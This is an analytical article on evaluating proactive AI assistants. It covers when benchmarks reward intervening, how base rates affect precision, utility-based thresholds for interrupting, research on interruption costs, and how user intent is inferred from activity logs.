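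The "false alarm" column in their table, which lists 51.85% for GPT-4o, is the share of offers that the judge rejected. In statistics, a false-alarm rate is usually the share of quiet moments when an alarm goes off. The column is just 100% minus precision, so it adds no information to the precision column and doesn't measure how often the assistant left the user alone.

The test set has 233 events, but the percentages for most models correspond exactly to whole-number counts out of 227. The table shows three examples.

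| | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Missed needs | Correct silences | "False alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 2 | 9 | 51.85% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2-7B | 111 | 112 | 0 | 4 | 50.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 66 | 94 | 62.69% |

Claude 3 Sonnet has the worst "false alarm" figure of the three models, but it made 42 unwelcome offers, compared with 112 from GPT-4o. It correctly stayed silent at 94 events, so silence was acceptable at at least that many. GPT-4o correctly stayed silent at nine. If the judge treats silence at a given event the same way for every model, GPT-4o spoke at 90% or more of the events where silence was acceptable. Claude 3 Sonnet also did poorly, but because it offered help too rarely, missing 66 needs.

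The fine-tuned model with the best F1 offered help at 223 of 227 events. Training had made its offers more acceptable but had not reduced how often it made them.

The "false alarm" figure can fall even when the assistant interrupts just as often. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o make up to three suggestions at once and counted the offer as accepted if the judge accepted any of them. The figure dropped from 51.85% to 36.44%, although GPT-4o offered help at about 97% of events, compared with 95% before. The user would also have had more to read at each interruption.

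GPT-4o's recall of 98% should be read with care, because the benchmark counts a need as missed only when the assistant stays silent. If the user needs help and the assistant offers the wrong kind, that counts as a rejected offer. GPT-4o was silent 11 times, and two of those silences were mistakes.

### Later models on the same events

The ProAgentBench table covers models from 2024 and 2025. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on ProactiveBench, using the original prompt and judge. The final column is again calculated from the published scores, and is approximate because those scores are averages of three runs.

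| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | Events at which it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 result) | 48.2% | 98.1% | 49.8% | 64.6% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 97.7% | 64.4% | 73.5% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.7% | 85.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.9% | 71.2% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 52.4% | 58.9% | 47.1% | 43% |

The strongest newer models are clearly better than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 offers help at three events in five, and the judge accepts about two thirds of its offers. Its F1 score is only one point higher than GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 makes about 60% more unwelcome offers. Not all newer models are better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers help less often than any other model in the table, yet the judge rejects more than half of its offers.

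Liu and colleagues also built a small, separate network to decide when to offer a suggestion. It represents the log as a graph, linking events to the files, applications and web pages they involve. A language model then writes the suggestion. When the team instead asked for a suggestion at every event, the average F1 across 14 language models fell by just 3.2 points, from 74.0% to 70.7%. They also used the network to block some of the offers from Lu and colleagues' two fine-tuned models. This cut calls to the language model by 21% to 25% and raised F1 by about one point.

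A user would certainly notice a quarter fewer offers, but F1 barely changes, partly because the annotators often accepted either silence or a suggestion. According to Liu and colleagues, about 24% of the test events require an offer. About 51% allow silence, made up of 14% where the annotators rejected every suggestion and 37% where either silence or a good suggestion was acceptable. Yes-or-no labels have no option for events where both are acceptable. With so many of these events, the benchmark rarely penalizes an assistant for speaking as long as its suggestions are good.

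*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher F1 on the same events, 86.61%, for a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The paper replaces the reward model with a majority vote of three language models, but compares its result with the 2024 scores, which came from the reward model. The 20-point gain over the earlier best therefore reflects changes in both the assistant and the judge.

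Fu and colleagues also report precision of 77.05%, recall of 98.88% and accuracy of 76.39%, which are consistent only if the model spoke at about 99% of events and almost never stayed silent correctly. A program that always spoke, with offers of the same quality, would have an F1 of about 87%. The published numbers support the claim that the judges liked more of the system's offers, but not the larger claim that it solves excessive intervention, which is how Fu and colleagues present it.

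More reasoning may help the newest models with timing. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's results on *Proactivity-Gym*, a set of simulated scenarios. The model's score for temporal allocation, the timing part of the test, rose from 10% without reasoning to 17.2% at the highest reasoning setting. Both scores are low, but they are not comparable with the accuracies above.

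### The same model when needs are rare

A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative moments is convenient for comparing models, but few people need help at half the moments of their day. The base rate makes a large difference to precision. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the base rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Recall is measured only on moments when the assistant should intervene, and the false-positive rate only on moments when it shouldn't, so both can stay the same while the proportion of each kind changes. The next table applies DeepSeek-V3.2's recall of 81.1% and false-positive rate of 52% to 1,000 moments.

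| Base rate | Moments of need | Needed offers | Unneeded offers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 500 | 406 | 261 | 61% |
| 25.3% | 253 | 205 | 391 | 34% |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 497 | 8% |

In ProAgentBench, 25.3% of recorded events involve a chatbot. In JARVIS-Bench's phone diaries, people flagged 5% of entries as moments of need. Neither figure reliably estimates how often an office worker wants help, but the true rate is more likely to be near them than near 50%. At a 5% rate, the model with the best zero-shot accuracy would make 12 unneeded offers for each one that met a need.

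The fine-tuned Llama model would do only a little better, with a precision of about 10% at the same base rate. The hypothetical careful assistant, which detects half of all needs and interrupts one in twenty of the moments when no help is needed, would have a precision of 34%. When needs are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall.

The calculation may exaggerate the drop in precision, because the 52% false-positive rate comes from negatives chosen to look like moments of need. An ordinary day has many easier ones. Suppose only a fifth of negatives are that hard, and DeepSeek-V3.2 intervenes at 5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would then be about 14%, and its precision at a 5% base rate would be 23% instead of 8%. These proportions are invented, and measuring the real ones would require running the model over whole recorded days.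 Wrong "no need" labels may also exaggerate the drop.

A language model can still get easy moments wrong. Lu and colleagues show three consecutive predictions from one log. A user opened a new browser tab, and the assistant offered to review the search history. Three seconds later the user switched to a code editor without doing anything there, and the assistant offered to open a terminal. Four seconds after that the user had still done nothing, and the assistant offered tutorials and help with writing code. The judge rejected all three offers. A model that behaves this way may score too well on a benchmark that leaves out such moments.

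### Measures that would show restraint

A timing report would benefit most from adding the false-positive rate, measured separately on hard and ordinary negatives. Unlike precision, this rate does not depend on how many positive cases the researchers include. With the two rates and an estimate of how often users need help, a reader can work out the expected precision.

Researchers should also report offers per hour. ProAgentBench has at most 57 events per recorded hour. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made one decision per event at the 25.3% base rate, with the same false-positive rate throughout, it would make about 34 offers an hour, 22 of them unneeded. A program that checks more often needs a much lower false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues note that a demonstration released with ProactiveBench checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. Such a program would need a false-positive rate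 of just over 1% to make only three unneeded offers an hour. A real product could block repeat offers for a few minutes, but then the test should include that rule.

Counting offers per hour requires continuous recordings. For *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 20 people recorded 92 hours of daily life with smart glasses or chest cameras and a phone. They then watched the recordings and marked the start and end of each period in which they would have accepted help. An offer anywhere inside the period counts as correct, which is more realistic than judging a single instant. *ProAgent* reports false detections and missed detections separately. F1 is not enough on its own, because in one experiment removing a final filter that withholds some of the assistant's messages nearly doubled the number of reminders on the display but barely changed F1.

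*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a benchmark with simulated phone users, also measures how often an assistant offers help separately from how often users accept. Gemini 3 Flash had a proposal rate of 19.1% and an acceptance rate of 67.1%. Together, the two rates distinguish an assistant that makes few offers and is usually right from one that is right equally often but makes many more offers.

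Calibration matters if the assistant is to adapt to different users. A model is calibrated if, among all the moments to which it gives a 30% chance of need, the user needs help at about 30%. Fu and colleagues derive a rule for speaking that depends on such probabilities. The assistant should offer help if

p<sub>accept</sub> ≥ C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + p<sub>need</sub> × C<sub>FN</sub>)

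Here p<sub>need</sub> is the probability that the user needs help, and p<sub>accept</sub> is the probability that the user would accept the offer. C<sub>FA</sub> is the penalty for an unwelcome offer, and C<sub>FN</sub> is the penalty for a missed need. If the two penalties are equal and the assistant is 90% sure the user needs help, it should speak when the chance of acceptance is at least 53%. If it is only 25% sure, the chance of acceptance should be at least 80%. If a missed deadline would hurt the user three times as much as an interruption, the threshold at 90% certainty falls from 53% to 27%.

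The rule works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. When Fu and colleagues applied it to an uncalibrated model, its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 76.0% for a fixed threshold of 50%.

The calibration figures that Liu and colleagues report for their timing network are poor. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequency of need by an average of 34 percentage points, and by 23 points after a standard correction. The corrected network's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.259, where lower is better. About 34% of the test events needed help by the definition used there, so predicting 34% every time would have scored 0.224. The network ranks moments better than chance, but its probabilities are too inaccurate to show to a user. One likely reason is that the base rate changed, since the team fitted the correction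 on events of which 55% needed help.

Models can still be compared fairly on ranking alone, by measuring their precision at a fixed rate of offers. Each model scores every moment and is allowed to offer help only at its highest-scoring moments, for example two an hour, so no model can gain by making more offers. Language models can supply these scores. Liu and colleagues asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models whether to speak and compared the probability of "yes" with that of "no".

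The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen moment of need gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The graph network reached 0.738 and the best language model 0.668. A third approach, in which a language model wrote a suggestion and any non-empty answer counted as a decision to intervene, reached 0.505. AUC is unaffected by the base rate, but it averages over the whole ranking. An assistant that intervenes twice an hour uses only the highest-scoring moments, and two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many of those are moments of need.

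## The right moment and the cost of interrupting

A model can rank moments by how likely the user is to need help, but the ranking doesn't determine how likely that need must be to justify interrupting. It also does little to identify the best moment to interrupt within a single period of need. Suppose someone is working on a budget at 14:00 when a colleague emails to move tomorrow's meeting to 15:00 today, at an office 20 minutes away. The person hasn't seen the email. An evaluator could label every moment from 14:00 to 15:00 as one when the person needs help, and an alert at any of them would then score as correct.

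The same alert affects the user very differently depending on when it arrives. At 14:01 the user is in the middle of a sum and loses their place. At 14:20 they have just saved the file and are stretching, so the alert barely disrupts them. At 14:58 it is accurate but too late to act on. An alert can also come too early. If the colleague had only suggested 15:00 and was still waiting for two other replies, an alert might have made the user rearrange the afternoon twice.

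### When an offer is worth making

The standard way to compare such moments comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. It read each email the user opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and could open the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

Horvitz assigned a value, or utility, to each of the four combinations of acting or staying silent when the user does or does not want the service. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then

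value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of silence = p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

The assistant should act when the first value is larger. Only two differences matter for this comparison. B is what the user gains from wanted help, u(act, wanted) − u(silent, wanted). C is what the user loses to an unwanted interruption, u(silent, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The two options are equally good when pB = (1 − p)C, which gives the threshold

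p* = C / (C + B)

Suppose an unwanted calendar window wastes one minute of the user's time and a wanted one saves four. The assistant should then open the window only when the probability that the user wants it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At 30%, opening it saves the user 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 minutes on average, and at 10% it wastes half a minute. Welcome help also interrupts, so B must be the time saved minus the time the interruption takes. If a draft saves five minutes of work but takes one minute to read, B is four minutes.

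The threshold is 20% because help saves four times as much time as an interruption wastes. At that ratio, the break-even precision is also 20%, so an assistant does more good than harm only if its user wants more than one in five of its offers. With a 5% base rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have a precision of 8%, and would waste 497 minutes of its user's time while saving 164.

Horvitz expected the threshold to change with the situation. Deep concentration on another task raises C. If a user interrupted in the middle of a calculation loses four minutes instead of one, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. A large screen lowers C because the calendar no longer covers the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant stays silent, which raises B and lowers the threshold. Fu and colleagues use a rule of the same form for language models.

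### Asking first

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. A question usually wastes less time than an unwanted action, but it delays a wanted one. Suppose an unwanted question wastes 15 seconds, and answering a welcome one takes 30 seconds, which reduces the benefit from 4 minutes to 3.5. The table shows the average gain or loss in minutes compared with staying silent.

| Probability that the user wants the appointment | Ask | Act |
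|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.06 | −0.75 |
| 20% | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 80% | +2.75 | +3.00 |

There are now two thresholds. Silence is best below about 7%, asking is best between 7% and 60%, and acting without asking is best above 60%. The middle range exists only if the question disturbs the user briefly. If it disturbed the user for a full minute, as the unwanted calendar does, asking would never be the best choice.

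If a question bothers the user only a little, it is also rational for the assistant to speak much more often. At the lower threshold, the user hears 14 unwanted questions for each welcome one. The calculation gives every question the same penalty, but the fourteenth in an afternoon is probably more irritating than the first. Tang and colleagues use separate penalties for interrupting and asking in their decision model, and a designer would probably also want the penalty for a question to rise with the number already asked.

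Horvitz let users set the utilities or move the two thresholds. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

### Waiting as a third choice

An assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, perhaps with a clearer idea of what the user needs. Tang and colleagues call this the option value of waiting, which the comparison so far leaves out.

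A simple case shows how much it can matter. Suppose that waiting two minutes would reveal for certain whether the user wants help, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by d. Speaking now is worth pB − (1 − p)C, as before. Waiting is worth p(B − d), because the assistant will then speak only if the user wants help. Speaking now is better when

p > C / (C + d)

The loss from delay, d, replaces the benefit, B, in the threshold. If C and d are both one minute, the threshold for speaking at once is 50%, compared with 20% under the basic rule. At a probability of 30%, an immediate offer gains 0.5 minutes on average and waiting gains 0.9. In practice, waiting doesn't reveal everything, so the true threshold would be between 20% and 50%. If the help is about to become useless, as happens just before the user has to leave for a meeting, d is nearly as large as B and there is little reason to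 wait.

LookOut had a basic form of this. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut delayed its offers using a default timing model based on these studies, and could learn a personal model by watching the user. The delays were only seconds long, but without them an offer could arrive before the user had read the message it was about.

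People make similar adjustments when they interrupt each other. In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design*, Edwards, Gould and colleagues (2021) asked participants to interrupt someone who was busy with a complex task. Participants spoke sooner when the matter was urgent, and often used cues in the other person's task to time the interruption.

### What interruptions do to people

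Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure the cost of an interruption, which is C in the formula. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters when the interruption itself stays the same. They first showed 25 people screen recordings of ordinary computer tasks and asked them to mark where one part ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between parts that most people recognised, such as after correcting a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be within a part, such as halfway through typing the correction.

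Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised short film clips and searched the web for publications. They did each kind of task four times, and were interrupted at the predicted best moment, at the predicted worst moment, at a random moment, or not at all. The interruption was a full-screen news paragraph, and the students had to choose a title for it before carrying on. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and triggered the interruption by hand.

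Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. The students also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their task when it interrupted at the best moment. (Adamczyk and Bailey's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from the worst moment, which would mean that annoyance more than doubled from best to worst.)

The comparison with random timing matters more for an assistant, because few designers would choose the worst moment on purpose. The evidence here is weaker, though. Average annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but time pressure was the only rating that differed significantly between the two. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed real differences. Part of the effect in the film task also arose because the pop-up covered a clip that the students had to summarise.

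Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on how quickly the students returned to them. But *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that tasks took significantly longer when messages arrived while people were evaluating the result of a step than when they arrived in other phases. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark and colleagues found that people who were interrupted during a laboratory email task finished sooner than those who weren't, apparently because they worked faster to make up for the lost time, but reported more stress, frustration and effort.

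These results are less contradictory than they look. Adamczyk and Bailey logged time in whole seconds, and they counted a student as back at work once the task's window was in front again, even if the student was still trying to remember what came next. They suggest that the long tasks may also have hidden small delays. People can also make up for an interruption by hurrying, so that it affects how they feel but not how long they take. They have less room to do this on a task that can't be hurried, such as checking whether a result is right. It seems safest to conclude that badly timed interruptions reliably feel worse and that they slow people down on some tasks.

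If C counted only lost working time, it would be about the same at Adamczyk and Bailey's best and worst moments for interrupting, even though the students clearly preferred one to the other.

Forced news quizzes are also a poor match for an assistant's offers, which people can ignore and which usually concern their work. Relevant interruptions seem to be less disruptive. In the instant-messaging study, people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages and to get back to their task afterwards.

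Field recordings give some idea of how often people are already interrupted. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. They received an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour. DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated 22 unneeded offers an hour on ProAgentBench would be about three times the combined rate of these alerts.

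Iqbal and Horvitz divided an interruption into three phases: preparing to leave the task, the diversion itself, and returning to the work. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program as a response to an alert if it came within 15 seconds. These responses took an average of 2.4 seconds for email and 1.7 for instant messages, which suggests that many people don't wait for a good stopping point once they have seen an alert. The assistant would therefore have to wait for one before interrupting. The wait need not be long, because participants spent less than a minute on average in one application before switching to another. Any activity log contains these switches, so an assistant could use them as a signal, though not every switch is a pause in thought.

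### Scoring a window instead of an instant

A benchmark should not treat one moment as the only right answer when several are acceptable. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests the timing of an assistant's contributions to group chats. It criticises related benchmarks for accepting only one moment, and judges timing by what the participants preferred. In earlier work on wearable assistants, Yang, Xu and colleagues let people mark the whole period in which they would have accepted help.

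*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to assistants that follow a conversation between a professional and a client and propose software actions. It uses 7,042 customer-support dialogues and 968 mortgage consultations. A language model reads each conversation in full and marks the turns at which each action would have been ready to carry out. If a refund becomes possible at turn 8, when the customer gives the order number, and remains useful until turn 12, its window is turns 8 to 12.

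Three scores describe an assistant's timing.

- **Proactive Timing** is the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of their window.
- **Fault Trigger Rate** is the share of actions marked as ready that fall outside the reference windows.
- **Ready Action Rate** is the share of proposed actions that the assistant marks as ready.

Proactive Timing does not penalise an assistant for being early. A refund proposed at turn 1 gets the same credit as one proposed at turn 10, and only a proposal after turn 12 fails. This is defensible for actions the assistant lists as pending, since preparing a refund disturbs nobody. The Fault Trigger Rate has to catch actions marked as ready too early, but it is unclear whether it does, because its formula tests whether an action belongs to a set that Ding and colleagues define as a set of turns rather than actions.

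They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. On the customer-support data, their two main versions scored 0.235 and 0.252 for Proactive Timing, while the models without this training, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored at most 0.227. Training raised the score by 57% in one version and 44% in the other, but it also roughly tripled the Fault Trigger Rate in both. The version with the best timing score had the highest fault rate of any system compared, at 10.9%.

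A model that proposes ready actions more freely will tend to do well on these measures. The overall index that Ding and colleagues use for ranking also counts a higher Ready Action Rate as an improvement in itself. The windows depend on hindsight, because the annotating model has access to the end of each conversation. It may therefore open a window before anyone present could have known that the action would be useful. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations are not ground truth, and they describe a procedure for having people mark the earliest valid time.

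*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) instead divides time into fixed intervals. An assistant reads the chat messages that arrive in each interval and either updates the user's timetable, by inserting, changing or deleting events, or does nothing. The chats are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly which change, if any, is due at each step. The False Detection Rate is the share of steps requiring no change where the assistant makes one anyway. The Missed Need Rate is the share of steps requiring a change where it makes none.

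| | False detections | Missed needs | Timetables fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 24.0% | – | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.7% | – | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 21.9% | 18.5% |
| People | 0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable at 96.5% of the steps that called for no change but at only 78% of those that did, so it was more likely to act when it shouldn't. A prompt that made it first reason about whether a response was necessary improved both rates. False detections fell to 26.5% and missed needs to 8.5%. (The text of the paper gives 40.8% for the false detections, but describes a fall of 70%, which fits the lower figure.)

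Reasoning looks less helpful in ProActor, where Ding and colleagues report that it worsened timing by about 10%. The difference may come mostly from the measures used. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering on the customer-support data, its Proactive Timing fell from 0.202 to 0.164, but its Fault Trigger Rate also fell, from 4.6% to 1.7%. Reasoning made the model hold back, which lowers a score that never penalises earliness but improves a false-detection rate.

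Fixed intervals can penalize an assistant twice for making the right change one step late, with a missed need at the first step and, if nothing else was due, a false detection at the second. The two rates also count all errors equally, although wrongly deleting a calendar entry can cause a missed appointment, while adding an unnecessary one is a nuisance. Only 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's deletions were correct, compared with 97% of DeepSeek-R1's.

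The most informative timing scores so far come from physical tasks. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people following instructions in a mixed-reality headset, such as how to bind a notebook. In the original sessions, people had to ask for the next step. The paper tests whether a model can tell when a step is complete and give the next instruction unasked. If the user spent ten seconds waiting or checking before asking, and the model would have spoken 1.5 seconds into that time, it gets credit for 85% of the possible time saving. The team separately counts the steps at which the model would have moved on at the wrong time, usually too soon.

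Over 1,179 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score, 0.655, when it received video every second. It saved 45% of the possible time but mistimed the instruction in 48% of steps. When the same model instead estimated how long a step would take and checked again after that time, its F1 fell to 0.530. It saved 32% of the possible time and mistimed the instruction in only 11% of steps. Ranking by F1 would favour the first version, which mistimes instructions too often to be practical. By a rough calculation, the first version is better only if a mistimed instruction wastes less than about a third of the time that a perfectly timed one saves. Few models did better than a simple rule that added a few seconds to an expert's time for the step.

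### The price that benchmarks leave out

Each of these benchmarks measures part of the cost of interrupting. An's survey of always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, argues that the same is true of the whole field. Research on interruptions between 1999 and 2017 treated their cost rigorously, but the assistants of the time could offer little. The language-model agents that followed in 2024 can offer a great deal, but work on them has addressed the cost "only in fragments". One project penalises false alarms, and others consider mental load, breaches of social norms, or computing expense. The survey finds no work that combines them.

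The utility function of Tang and colleagues subtracts several costs from the benefit, each with its own weight. But the weights have no measured values because, according to An, open-ended assistance has no validated outcome from which to learn them.

Mobile health apps can use such an outcome to find out when prompts help. At each of many decision points, an app can decide at random whether to send a prompt, then measure a validated result soon afterwards. Suppose an app that encourages walking tosses a coin five times a day and counts the user's steps over the next half hour. The effect of prompting is the difference in steps between the prompted and unprompted half hours, so data from both are equally useful. If prompts add 120 steps after lunch and none during meetings, the app should send them after lunch and not during meetings.

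An assistant on a computer could also decide at random whether to interrupt, but it isn't clear which outcome it should measure afterwards. The user may be writing, shopping or looking for a lost file, and no single number measures success in all three. Whether the user accepts help is a poor substitute, because Lumière's novices followed irrelevant advice. An argues that reinforcement learning can't train a proactive assistant soundly without a shared and validated reward. *ProActor* illustrates the risk, since optimising the available scores produced a model that triggered more faulty actions.

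The argument is strongest for assistants that try to help with everything. Bounded tasks do have usable outcomes. Andrist and colleagues use the time saved on each step, and a calendar assistant could count missed appointments. These measures leave out annoyance, but a developer could randomise offers within one kind of task and ask users for a quick rating afterwards.

An proposed a benchmark with an explicit cost term and tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of seeded labels. The scoring distinguished between the reference policies, which is a sensible check, but this test cannot show that the costs match what users feel.

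### Whether one cost figure can serve everyone

A benchmark that penalizes unwanted offers must set the size of the penalty, and any single value will be wrong for many users. Suppose three people would each save four minutes from help they want, but an unwanted offer would lose the first person 15 seconds, the second one minute and the third four minutes. Offering help saves them time on average only when the probability that they want it is above 6%, 20% and 50%, respectively.

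If the assistant uses a 20% threshold for all of them, its errors affect some users more than others. At a 10% chance of need, it stays silent, and the first person misses an average gain of about ten seconds. At 30%, it speaks, and the third person loses an average of 1.6 minutes. A default that interrupts sensitive users too often can therefore do more harm than one that offers tolerant users too little help, at least when the benefits are similar. The same person's tolerance may also vary, matching the first user's in the morning and the third's an hour before a deadline.

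A benchmark can report results for several values instead of choosing one. This is useful for the two assistants compared at the start, which both have an F1 score of 53%. In a day, one made 16 needed offers and 24 unneeded ones, while the other made 8 needed and 2 unneeded. The table gives the net minutes each assistant saves its user if a needed offer is worth four minutes.

| Cost of an unneeded offer | Talkative assistant | Sparing assistant |
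|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 58 | 31.5 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 30 |
| 2 minutes | 16 | 28 |
| 4 minutes | −32 | 24 |

The sparing assistant becomes the better choice once an unneeded offer is as bad for the user as losing about a minute and a half. Readers who know roughly how much they dislike interruptions could use such a table to pick the right assistant, which they couldn't do with the F1 score. The table would also show that the sparing assistant is the safer default when the developer doesn't know the user, because its benefit hardly changes across the range.

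## Inferring what the user wants from screen and interaction history

The assistant also has to work out from the log what the user wants, because even a well-timed offer wastes the user's time if it is for the wrong kind of help.

Suppose someone looks at flights to Lisbon for Friday the 12th. They switch to their calendar, which shows a dentist appointment that afternoon, and then to a chat where their friend Ana asked an hour ago, "Any news about the 12th?" They return to the flights, change the date to Saturday, and open the chat again without typing anything.

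This trace has several plausible readings. The user may be looking for a cheaper fare, or for a flight that doesn't clash with the dentist. They may have settled on Saturday and be wondering how to tell Ana. Or Ana may be flying, and the user wants to know when to pick her up. Depending on the reading, the best help could be a price comparison, a new dentist's appointment, a draft message or a reminder to leave for the airport.

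### What counts as an intent

An intent falls between a click and a life goal in scope. Assuming the user is the one flying, the table separates intent from three other things a model could try to infer from the trace.

| | In the flight trace |
|---|---|
| Current activity | Comparing flights on two dates |
| Next click | The chat's text box |
| Intent | Find a flight to Lisbon that avoids the dentist's appointment |
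| Long-term goal | See more of Ana |

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines an intention as a self-contained objective behind an unbroken series of actions on a phone. It must be specific enough for software to carry out, such as "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan". An intention is therefore broader than the next click, which would save the user a second at most if predicted, and narrower than a long-term goal, which no single offer can fulfil.

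GUIDE tests whether a model can infer what the user is trying to achieve in the clip it is watching, while *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can predict what the user will want next. In *PIRA-Bench*'s example, an assistant that sees two friends planning a meal in a chat should propose booking the restaurant before anyone opens a booking app. Predicting a task is harder than recognising one in progress, but it can save more work because the user hasn't started yet.

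Knowing the user's intent also doesn't determine what help to offer. In one GUIDE example, the user intends to create a progress bar and needs a guide to text effects. Another user with the same intent might want the software to draw the bar, or might want no help.

### The forms an answer can take

| Form | Possible answer for the flight trace | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Information lookup | Share of exact matches |
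| Multiple choice | The option "Find a flight that avoids the appointment" | Share of correct choices |
| Sentence | "Find a Saturday flight to Lisbon" | Similarity to the user's own words, or a judge's verdict |
| Set of intents | Find a Saturday flight; tell Ana about the new date | F1 against a reference set |
| Executable task | A flight search with the city and date filled in | Whether it does the same thing as a reference task |

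Categories are the easiest to score but give the assistant the least information. ProAgentBench has 16, including translation and data analysis. "Information lookup" would be correct whether the user wanted fares or Ana's landing time. It also overlaps with "knowledge Q&A", and a model that confuses the two gets no credit.

Information lookup makes up 35.1% of the recorded requests. A program that ignored the screen and always guessed information lookup would therefore be right about 35% of the time, if the test events have the same mix as the full dataset. Without training or worked examples, the six models that Tang and colleagues tested scored between 28.4% and 37.1%, so the best was only about two points better than that program.

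Multiple choice makes the task easier because the right answer is among the options. With four options, guessing scores 25%. GUIDE also has a stricter version, in which the model must prefer the right answer to each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons. Independent guesses would pass all three 12.5% of the time. The stricter version lowers Claude 4.5 Sonnet's intent score from 71.4% to 65.4%, and lowers the score of a smaller model, InternVideo2.5, from 43.8% to 28.0%.

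*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires the assistant to give an executable answer by choosing from 63 phone functions and filling in the details, so a vague offer such as "help with the trip" cannot pass. A language model judges whether the answer does the same thing as a reference answer, and it agreed with human experts 98% of the time. However, the assistant gets no credit for a good idea that none of the functions can carry out.

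### Why a cosine score needs a reference point

Sentences are harder to score because people can express the same intent in many ways. Several benchmarks use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

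It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

ProAgentBench scores how similar a model's predicted request is to the one the user typed. Without training, the models scored between 0.275 and 0.286. Tang and colleagues call these scores low, but their results tables don't include a score for random pairs, such as a prediction matched with a request from another moment. That score is rarely zero, because two chatbot requests from the same group of students share a language, a style and often a subject. It also depends on the embedding model, because some models rate unrelated sentences as more similar than others do.

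Suppose that two descriptions of the same request score 0.80 on average. If r is the score of a random pair, a prediction that scores s has covered this share of the distance from random to correct:

(s − r) / (0.80 − r)

For a score of 0.28, the answer is 33% if random pairs score 0.02 and 5% if they score 0.25. If random pairs score 0.30, the prediction is worse than random. The published scores are compatible with all three cases.

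A rise in similarity can also be misleading, because a model may learn to write like the users without understanding them any better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *FingerTip 20K*, where they asked models to predict what phone users were about to do and scored the answers in two ways. The similarity score averages cosine similarity with a measure of how many characters must change to turn the answer into the reference sentence. The success rate is the share of answers that a language model judges to express the same intent as the reference.

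| | Similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| The same model, trained on 1,000 examples | 0.50 | 11.8% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max, untrained | 0.39 | 12.8% |
| People | 0.57 | 30.3% |

After training on 1,000 examples, the small model had a similarity score close to people's, but its success rate was still well under half of theirs. Qwen-QVQ-Max identified slightly more intents correctly than the small model, though its similarity score was much lower. The small model probably learned how users phrase an intent, which in this dataset usually means naming the app and then the desired result.

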